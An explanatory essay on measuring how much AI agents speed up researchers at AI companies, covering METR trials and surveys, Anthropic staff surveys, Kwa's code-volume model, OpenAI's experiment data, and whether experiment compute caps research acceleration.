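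METR considers these figures soft upper bounds on how much each person gained. When METR checked the model's time estimates against 34 human estimates, the model's were usually longer. The records also leave out work the staff did without agents, and they include Cadillac tasks, which the staff would not otherwise have done. In a checked sample of one staff member's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated by-hand time. Several staff members also estimated their own speedups, and all their estimates were lower than the calculated ones, though they knew about the 2025 trial and may have been unusually cautious as a result.

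### What 349 workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

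The difference between speed and value would be explained by people spending part of their time on Cadillac tasks. METR had expected a larger difference.

Respondents' median estimate of their gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in the early trial believed at the time, although AI was actually slowing them down. Surveys can therefore produce similar results because people share the same mistaken impression. If respondents in 2026 overestimated as much as those developers did, a reported 2 would mean a true gain of about 1.3, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size.

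METR found other signs that some answers were too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR leans toward thinking these were more accurate because the staff knew about the earlier results. The sample may also be unusually enthusiastic, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

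The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence of a large gain. Employers get most of the benefit when an employee produces more, so the amount an employee would give up is a poor measure of what AI is worth to a company.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed people much closer to frontier research. The last figure in the table is a geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers. It gives less weight to extreme answers than an ordinary mean. For answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary mean is 5.

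| Survey | Who answered | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Mean 2.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 staff, in a Slack poll | Geometric mean about 4 times |

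These figures don't form a reliable trend, because Anthropic asked different groups and summarized their answers differently. The mean fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which may have more to do with who answered than with the models. The groups were also small enough for one high answer to raise the mean noticeably. The highest answer for Opus 4.6 was an eightfold gain, and if only one person gave it, leaving it out would lower the mean from 2.5 to about 2.2.

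For Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose heavy users and had each spend more than two hours testing the model on their own work. This was a sensible way to find out what expert users could do with the model, but it is weak evidence about the typical employee. The 2025 survey covered a broader group, but its answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

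#### What METR criticized

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the Opus 4.6 survey, which Anthropic used mainly to ask whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR objected that the survey had only 16 responses and that its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered every probability from zero to just under 50%. The survey's title named the safety threshold that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and a heading described the abilities it asked about as ones "we don't expect to see".

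Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose initial answers implied a more capable model. In its May 2026 summary, METR added that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Most of these faults would make AI look less capable, whereas the developers in the trial erred in the opposite direction. The review also doesn't cover Mythos Preview or its fourfold figure. But one of METR's objections, that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, applies to all such surveys. METR separately suspects that Anthropic's staff answer the productivity question by estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI. That measure, the third row of the first table, overstates the gain in value.

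#### Doubts about the fourfold figure

Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the survey question behind the fourfold figure, so outsiders couldn't tell what the answers meant. They could refer to researcher uplift, or only to how much longer that week's tasks would have taken by hand. The first would be a much larger gain. Redwood's own low-confidence estimate of researcher uplift was about 1.55, based on judgement rather than measurement inside Anthropic. Even so, the gap between 1.55 and 4 shows how little can be concluded from the published survey. Kwa's estimate from code volume falls between the two and is also disputed.

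Anthropic has some evidence that people initially overestimate what AI contributes to research. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than they had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic only followed up on positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had underrated.

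### What the results mean for AI research

Most of the people in these studies do not do frontier AI research, but parts of their work resemble it. An engineer who maintains a company's main training software, like the developers in the 2025 trial, works on a large codebase where mistakes have serious consequences and much of the important knowledge isn't written down. The situation is nearly the opposite for a researcher who writes a short script for one experiment and then throws it away. One Anthropic employee said that throwaway research code "goes straight to Claude". The trial's result would apply much better to the engineer than to the researcher, and it doesn't cover choosing experiments or interpreting results, because all the tasks were programming.

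The follow-up trial is least informative about the heaviest users of coding agents, who matter most here. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile spend almost ten times as much on these agents as the median researcher. Such heavy users are the most likely to refuse to work without AI, and if they do take part, their time is the hardest to measure because they run many agents. A trial can therefore measure its participants accurately and still miss most of the gain at a frontier company.

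METR's survey included researchers, but its sample was broad, and METR hopes to repeat the survey inside major AI companies. Anthropic's surveys had the right participants but asked them vague or leading questions about a product their employer sells. Together, the evidence makes a researcher uplift between 1.5 and 4 plausible for Anthropic in spring 2026. The models have improved considerably since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

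None of these designs measures research speedup either, because the pace of research also depends on compute for experiments. This is one reason Anthropic estimated that a fourfold uplift would make its overall progress less than twice as fast.

### A better trial

METR has suggested several improvements, such as shorter and more intensive trials with better pay, and letting participants work on several tasks at once. For surveys, it recommends asking about value and putting the questions to managers or people who study productivity. An AI company could combine these ideas in a trial of real research projects, each lasting a week or two:

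1. Senior researchers who won't take part choose the projects and write down what a useful result would be.
2. Chance decides whether a team does each project with the newest agents or with agents from a year earlier.
3. Teams run as many agents as they like, but every project gets the same experiment compute.
4. The company records the hours people work and the days until they have a result.
5. Reviewers who don't know which agents a team used grade the value of the result. Abandoned projects stay in the analysis and count as failures.

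If a trial compares new agents with old ones, nobody has to give up AI, so heavy users have less reason to decline to take part. METR's experiment on speeding up a training script used the same kind of comparison. Participants should also forecast their speed beforehand and estimate it again afterwards. If the company learned that its researchers typically overestimate their speed by, say, 30%, it could correct for this in its surveys, which are much cheaper than trials.

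Such a trial would not show the gain over having no AI, which is what Anthropic and Redwood disagree about. To measure that, some participants would have to do a few shorter tasks without AI. An uplift of 1.55 on those tasks would cut the time by about 35%, while an uplift of 4 would cut it by 75%. The 2025 trial took only about 490 hours of work, and its interval was 37 percentage points wide, so a trial of similar size might distinguish the two. But research tasks vary more than bug fixes and might require a larger sample.

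A trial also takes up more researcher time when the speedup is larger. If AI makes researchers four times as fast, a task that now takes two hours will take eight without AI, so the company loses six hours of a researcher's time on every such task it assigns to the comparison group.

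## How speedups on single tasks combine into a faster researcher

Trials and surveys try to measure a researcher's whole gain at once. Another approach is to measure the speedup on each kind of task and calculate what the speedups add up to. The simplest way to do this is Amdahl's law. If each kind of task takes up a share *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …).

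The earlier formula for the Gemini kernel is the same law applied to a single task.

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of a 50-hour week writing code, 20% running experiments, and 40% deciding what to try and what the results mean. AI makes her coding ten times faster and the work of running experiments four times faster, but doesn't help with the decisions.

| Case | Coding | Running experiments | Decisions | Total | Speedup |
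|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 50 hours | 1 |
| With AI | 2 | 2.5 | 20 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited speed on coding and experiments | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| With AI, and decisions 1.5 times faster | 2 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 2.8 |

A small improvement in the lagging part can therefore save more time than a large one in either of the other two. Once her coding is ten times faster, doubling its speed saves her one hour a week, while making her decisions 10% faster saves almost two.

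Anthropic has already run into this limit. As the company produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Review can be a bigger problem than Amdahl's law implies, because the slow part is constant in the law, while review time grows with the amount of code. Someone who used to spend two and a half hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 20 hours to read eight times as much.

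The law also assumes a fixed mix of tasks, with each result taking the same amounts of code, experiments and thought as before. This describes a training run well, because it repeats the same operations however fast each one is, but researchers can change the mix. A researcher who used to spend a day working out which of five designs was the most promising can now have agents build all five and compare them. She uses more code and less thought for each result, so she gains more than the law predicts.

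### When researchers can change the mix

Economists handle this kind of flexibility with a production function, a formula that gives the output from the amounts of each input. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *C*^α × *N*^(1−α).

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of all other work, and α is the share of time that coding took before AI. The sign ^ means "to the power of", and *Y*, *C* and *N* are all set to 1 before AI. If α is 0.5, doubling the code raises research output by about 41%. More code always raises output, but each extra line raises it by less than the one before.

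With this function, a researcher does best by spending the same share of her time on coding no matter how fast coding gets. An hour of coding produces more code, but each line is worth less, and the two effects cancel out.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function is more general, because it includes the elasticity of substitution, σ:

*Y* = (α × *C*^ρ + (1 − α) × *N*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

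Economists call code and other work complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. If they are complements, a researcher with many finished experiments needs time to interpret them more than another experiment. As σ approaches 1, the CES production function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. When σ is 0, code and other work are perfect complements, so the scarcer one determines output, and the result is Amdahl's law.

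The choice of σ makes an enormous difference. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, her coding is now ten times faster, and she divides her time so as to get the most research done:

| σ | Share of time she now spends coding | Increase in code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 times | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.8 times | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 3.2 |
| 2 | 91% | 18 times | 5.5 |

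Even a perfect trial of coding speed would therefore leave her uplift uncertain by a factor of three.

### From eight times the code to an uplift

In a July 2026 note, Kwa avoids much of this uncertainty by starting from how much code people produce rather than how fast they produce it. Anthropic's data show that the amount of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. By Kwa's account, it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

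The amount of code is informative because it depends on two things: how fast people can code, and how much of their time they think coding deserves. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. With a CES function and a coding speedup of *s*, the researcher uplift *A* is then

*A* = (α × *s*^(σ−1) + 1 − α)^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes *A* = *s*^α. The code multiple *M*, the factor by which code output has grown, is the coding speedup multiplied by the change in coding time. That works out as

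*M* = *s*^σ × *A*^(1−σ).

Since Anthropic reports that *M* is 8, only one coding speedup fits each value of σ, and that speedup determines the uplift. If σ is 0.5, the coding speedup must be 23.3, which gives an uplift of 2.75. As a check, their square roots are about 4.83 and 1.66, which multiply to about 8.

Kwa sets α at 0.5, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. The results are:

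| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

#### Why the answer barely moves

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. That speedup frees up a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code.

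The effects also cancel so neatly partly by luck. Kwa shows that, for values of σ near 1, they cancel exactly when the code multiple is *e*², or about 7.39, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. If Anthropic's engineers were merging 20 times as much code, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the method will become less precise if code output keeps growing.

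The share of time spent on coding matters much more than σ. With Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of the time, 2.8 if it took half, and 4.3 if it took 70%. The uplift is below two whenever coding took less than a third of the time. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

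#### Why perfect complements don't fit

The eightfold figure also limits how low σ can be. Suppose every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, she could at most double her other work, by spending all her time on it. She would then need only twice as much code, so she would not produce eight times as much if she spent her time well.

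Kwa argues that σ is probably at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors now spent less than 17% of their time on it, and Kwa finds both unlikely. Anthropic could test this by measuring how its researchers spend their time. If the share spent on coding had stayed about the same, that would suggest σ is near 1.

To use the formulas, we first have to decide what counts as coding. One Anthropic employee had written no code personally for about five months, but may have spent much of that time telling agents what to write and checking the results. The formulas only make sense if those hours count as coding.

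If Kwa is right, this is evidence against the strictest version of the view that the weakest skill determines overall speed, at least within one researcher's work. It doesn't show whether more code can make up for a shortage of computing power, which depends on a separate elasticity.

### Reasons to discount the eightfold figure

The calculation treats every merged line as equally useful, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. According to Kwa, their changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in merged lines by 1.83 to adjust for this extra length gives a 4.4-fold increase in code and an uplift of about 2.1.

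Kwa doubts that wordy code accounts for more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. Most of the later rise to eight times the old level must therefore have another cause. But wordiness could get worse as coding gets faster, because people who no longer have time to read the code won't notice it is bloated.

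It is harder to judge how much the new code is worth. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built web interfaces for watching long agent runs, and have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but they probably did more for the reliability of Anthropic's service than for its next model.

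Redwood Research made a similar argument in 2025, guessing that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the argument would require the quality of Anthropic's code to have fallen a long way. That is a fair point about bugs, but well-written code with little value, such as a dashboard nobody needs, can still pass review.

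Evidence from outside the AI companies supports the general worry. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a finding that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases on GitHub. A release is often not the final product, so the effect on finished features may be even smaller.

If people choose their tasks sensibly, the extra code can't be completely useless. Suppose AI makes a minor task 25 times faster, so that an hour on it produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand. If that is a better use of the hour than writing important code by hand, then minor code that would take an hour by hand must be worth at least 1/25 as much as important code that takes an hour by hand. A CES function already accounts for some of the extra code's lower value, because it values each additional piece of code less than the one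 before. Kwa would apply a further discount only if people were producing more low-value code than the function predicts.

#### Low-stakes code

AI probably also helps more with code that matters less, such as throwaway scripts. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes, and setting the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. In the model, the two kinds are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

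If low-stakes and high-stakes coding each used to take half the coding time, low-stakes coding must now be 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster to produce eight times as many lines in total. Most of the extra lines are low-stakes code, so the code's total value rises only about 6.2 times. The uplift is the square root of that, or 2.49.

Kwa also tries other splits, with low-stakes code taking 30% to 90% of coding time, and gets uplifts of 2.33 to 2.66. For the uneven splits, the note's formula for the value of code doesn't quite match its rule for dividing the time. Matching formulas give a range of roughly 2.4 to 2.8, so the conclusion changes little.

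Kwa thinks AI is unlikely to be speeding up a small amount of unimportant coding by a factor of more than 20 while barely helping with anything else. Kwa's reason is that people at these companies now write very little code by hand, and presumably wouldn't have stopped if agents were no help with the important parts.

#### Time spent badly

The most serious objection is that researchers may not divide their time well. Suppose code and other work are perfect complements, and coding becomes eight times faster. A researcher who enjoys working with agents keeps coding for half her week. She merges eight times as much code but does no more of the other work, so her research output doesn't rise. If she had moved enough of her coding time to the other work, her output would have been 1.8 times as high.

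The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with no gain at all if people spend their time badly enough. So the argument against perfect complements depends on the assumption that researchers use their time sensibly. Someone already confident that code can't replace judgement could reasonably conclude instead that Anthropic's staff are writing too much code.

A mistake that extreme is hard to believe at a company with strong reasons to notice it. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one obvious motive. But milder versions are plausible. Kwa points out that writing code is often more fun than it used to be, and that convenience and company policy also affect how people spend their time. The problem may grow as the uplift increases, since faster tools let people produce more code they don't need.

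#### Who counts as a contributor

Anthropic divides its code by the number of active contributors, meaning anyone who has written merged code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start to code with Claude's help, they will probably lower the average. If people who rarely wrote code have stopped, the average will rise even if nobody has become faster. Kwa doesn't expect either effect to be large. The baseline is also slightly unclear, because Anthropic compares the figure with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another.

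A bigger issue is that eight is an average over people whose gains may differ a lot. If one contributor in ten merges 53 times as much code as before and the others merge three times as much, the average is still eight. With Cobb-Douglas and a coding share of one half, the heavy user's uplift is 7.3 and everyone else's is 1.7, so the average uplift is 2.3 instead of 2.8. The research gain would be even smaller if the heavy users mostly worked on products for customers.

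### How far the discounts go

In comments on a draft of Kwa's note, Nate Rush, a coauthor of the 2025 trial, agreed that a twofold uplift for a single researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the multiple for Anthropic's real code is closer to 2.5 than to eight. Rush also took the question of who counts as a contributor more seriously than Kwa did.

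The table applies Cobb-Douglas to both views. The exact result of Rush's two discounts is 8 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2, or about 2.7.

| Assumption about the code | Real increase in code | Uplift if coding took 40% of the time | If 50% | If 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts in full | 8 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Rush's two discounts | 2.7 times | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

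Rush's discounts are guesses, but moderate ones, and together they bring the uplift below two in every column. Kwa considers an uplift that low unlikely and estimates about 2.5. The difference depends on facts that Anthropic could check, for instance by asking independent engineers to rate a sample of merged changes for wordiness and usefulness. In another publication from the same month, METR (2026) is closer to Rush's view and describes code production as difficult to map to research and development productivity.

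All these figures count only AI's help with code. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's figure of 2.83 rises to 3.22, and the 1.6 based on Rush's discounts rises to about 1.9. Staff surveys suggest an even higher figure, but they have their own problems.

Some of the most valuable help adds hardly any code, so counting merged lines would mostly miss it. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days, a roughly tenfold speedup, and allowed a great deal of research to resume.

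### Code and tokens at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures point in the same direction but are harder to use in these formulas. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster, and in November it included lines of code changed among its measures of research output. A count of changed lines can include deletions and repeated rewrites, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's count of merged lines. OpenAI also cautions that although code is easy to count, nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

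The number of experiments researchers run is a closer measure of research output than the amount of code they write. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company started tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot over that period, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

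Tokens are a much worse measure than code. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. At Anthropic, merged code per person only about tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Differences between the companies may explain some of the gap, but agents also write plans, commands and failed attempts that never reach a codebase. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens as before, but presumably didn't do 13 times as much legal work.

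The Cobb-Douglas formula requires the amount of finished work, and researchers use up tokens in doing that work, much as they use electricity. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the fiftyfold increase in tokens as a fiftyfold increase in code, which would give an uplift of about seven.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the finished work more directly, using the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each merged change, three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it alone and without AI. Epoch AI then totals the estimates for each contributor on each day. On a small but growing share of these days, a contributor merged work estimated at more than 24 hours. If the estimates are about right and the work was done on the day it was merged, at least some engineers are getting large speedups on some days.

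This method should be less sensitive to verbose code than a line count, because a long change may be no harder to reproduce than a short one. But models can overestimate how long people need, as METR found when it checked a model's estimates for its own staff. The time a change would take by hand also doesn't show whether the change was worth making. And Codex is a product, so even perfect estimates for its repository would show little about how much faster OpenAI's researchers improve their training methods.

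## Computing power for experiments as a limit

Researchers still have to test their ideas, and coding faster doesn't give them more chips to run the tests on. Many people therefore expect experiment compute to limit how much AI can speed up research. Whether they are right depends on how much better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, which is hard to measure.

### Why faster researchers might end up waiting

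Researchers can't work out on paper which training methods will succeed, so they have to try them, and a small trial often isn't enough. For example, a filter that removes near-copies of web pages might pass every small test and still clash with something in the main training run, such as a schedule that deliberately shows the model the best pages several times.

These trials take a lot of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, such as checking that a method still works at larger sizes. The supply of chips is also slow to grow. A better model can speed up a company's researchers within weeks, but a new data center takes far longer to build.

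Suppose a team has 50 ideas a week and a cluster that can test 50. With agents, it comes up with 200. The team gains something by testing only the best 50, but the other 150 wait, and speeding the team up further would mostly lengthen the queue. As the easy discoveries run out, each new one also takes more experiments, so a cluster of fixed size produces fewer of them. The company can move chips from serving customers to experiments, but each chip it moves adds capacity only once.

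Some skeptics add that running many more small experiments would help little, because companies learn mostly from a few large runs. They also point out that rich companies could have hired more engineers if engineering time had been the main limit. Agents also need chips, and the median OpenAI researcher's agent use would cost $2,400 a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, although it presumably costs OpenAI less.

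The point about hiring is weaker than it looks because no company can hire engineers who work ten times as fast, day and night, and need no managers. Besides launching experiments, good engineers reduce the computing power each one needs, which eases the shortage of chips.

Some economic models leave out experiment compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), "compute" means only the compute that runs automated researchers, although the paper acknowledges that experiment compute could hold back progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates these two uses of compute and lists both as possible bottlenecks, along with human labor, data and training compute.

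### What OpenAI's figures show

If compute were the main limit, a company's output of code should rise much faster than its number of experiments. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its compute was growing too, so the record doesn't show whether compute was the main limit. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

The company published newer charts in November. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out that experiments per researcher had almost leveled out. Meanwhile, researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, and lines of code had followed a similar trend.

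The compute argument predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. If a cluster doubles in size and the average experiment does too, the number of experiments stays the same, but researchers learn more from each one. Researchers may also be dropping weak ideas before testing them, which would be a gain. And OpenAI tightened security in its research environments in July and August, which may have slowed some work. Data on chip-hours per experiment and queue times would help to separate these explanations.

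OpenAI quickly found other uses for its chips after one of the new restrictions. On August 7, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. This increase offset about 85% of the drop. The percentages imply that, of every 100 GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, about 25 were initially assigned to Astra-class models and 75 to others. A week later, the numbers were about 10 and 87.

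So OpenAI's researchers had other work ready for almost all the freed chips, which fits the claim that compute is scarce. But a company pays for its chips whether it uses them or not, so it will run even fairly unpromising experiments rather than leave chips idle. The figures don't show how valuable the replacement work was. If it was nearly as valuable as the Astra work, the company has many good ideas it lacks the chips to test, but if it was much less valuable, good ideas may be scarcer than chips.

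According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further. This is evidence that computing power does not yet tightly limit research there. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's computing power for experiments has been growing quickly.

### How low the ceiling could be

The CES function from the discussion of coding also works for labor and compute. Suppose the two have equal weights and start at 1, and labor then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is negative, the labor term shrinks toward zero and only the compute term remains. The research speedup can then never exceed

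0.5^(1/ρ).

| σ | ρ | 4 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With four times the labor, the research speedup is between 1.6 and 2 in every row, but with 100 times the labor, the highest speedup is five times the lowest. A company with a researcher uplift of four or less therefore can't learn much about its ceiling from its own recent progress.

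The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At ρ = −0.4, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.4. The ceiling rises in proportion to experiment compute, so a company that doubles its compute doubles the largest speedup it can reach.

### Whether estimates from factories apply

Economists have estimated σ for many industries, and Epoch AI has used one of these estimates to argue that compute would soon limit AI research. That estimate came from a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labor and capital, such as machines and buildings, at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Other estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

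Tom Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that these numbers overstate how much of a bottleneck compute will be. The essay is about a future in which AI does all the research, but most of its points also apply before then.

The estimates of σ come from data in which the amount of labor per unit of capital typically varies by a factor of only about two, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction for hundreds or thousands of times as much labor. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because producers eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. This may be too optimistic, since finding a better way to use a cluster also takes experiments. And if the estimates are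 unreliable this far outside the data, the true ceiling could be lower than they imply as well as higher.

Factory data also show what happens when a company adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but it makes sense that better researchers would waste fewer experiments. But the gain would depend on AI having good research judgement, so a system that only codes quickly would provide little of it.

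#### Compute or experiments

Forethought next objects that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given ability, the same cluster can run twice as many experiments at that ability. Better methods therefore allow more experiments even without new chips.

A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these doesn't rise because the largest runs use up the efficiency gains too. Forethought answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller tests. It also argues that methods have kept improving over the past decade, even though the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips and made near-frontier experiments much scarcer.

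However, the growth of training runs may have helped. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run. Mixture of Experts, for example, divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. In Davidson's made-up numbers, it might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient.

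Growth in training compute can make a year's improvement in methods look larger than it would have been with fixed compute. Suppose a company used 10 units of compute for its main run in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 100 units to match the 2026 model, so its methods appear to have become 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods on a 10-unit run, the old methods would have needed only 25 units to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson expects the distortion to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their runs don't grow much in that time. Companies could settle the question by publishing both calculations.

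#### Whether a low ceiling is believable

Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible on their face. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller sizes, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of software, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Forethought therefore doubts that the ceiling could be below 10, or even below 30, and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. It thinks the difference between those two values matters little at first, but with a thousand times the labor, the CES function gives a research speedup of about 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0.

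A skeptic could accept a low ceiling, since Forethought's view rests on conversations with AI researchers and its own reasoning. A thought experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that ceiling. At ρ = −1, the CES function implies that a company with the same chips as OpenAI, but with researchers who think ten times more slowly, would do research 5.5 times more slowly. Yet it also implies that making OpenAI's own researchers ten times faster would speed up research only 1.8 times. It would be an odd coincidence if extra thinking speed stopped helping much right at the human level.

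It might not be a coincidence, because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and they have good reason to balance the two. A company with slow thinkers would probably have bought fewer chips and hired more people. The thought experiment makes a very low ceiling less plausible but doesn't rule one out.

Forethought's remaining objection is that research can take several routes, and only one of them has to avoid the shortage of chips. For example, a company might improve the software around its models or collect better data. This is a good reason to expect some progress to continue, but the routes that need little compute may also be the first to stop producing gains.

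### Four companies and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at AI companies instead of borrowing an existing estimate. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute is a good substitute for people, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee, but the ratio should have changed much less if compute is nearly useless without people to plan the experiments. In the simplest version, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

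That version gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labor are good substitutes and that limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and got a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

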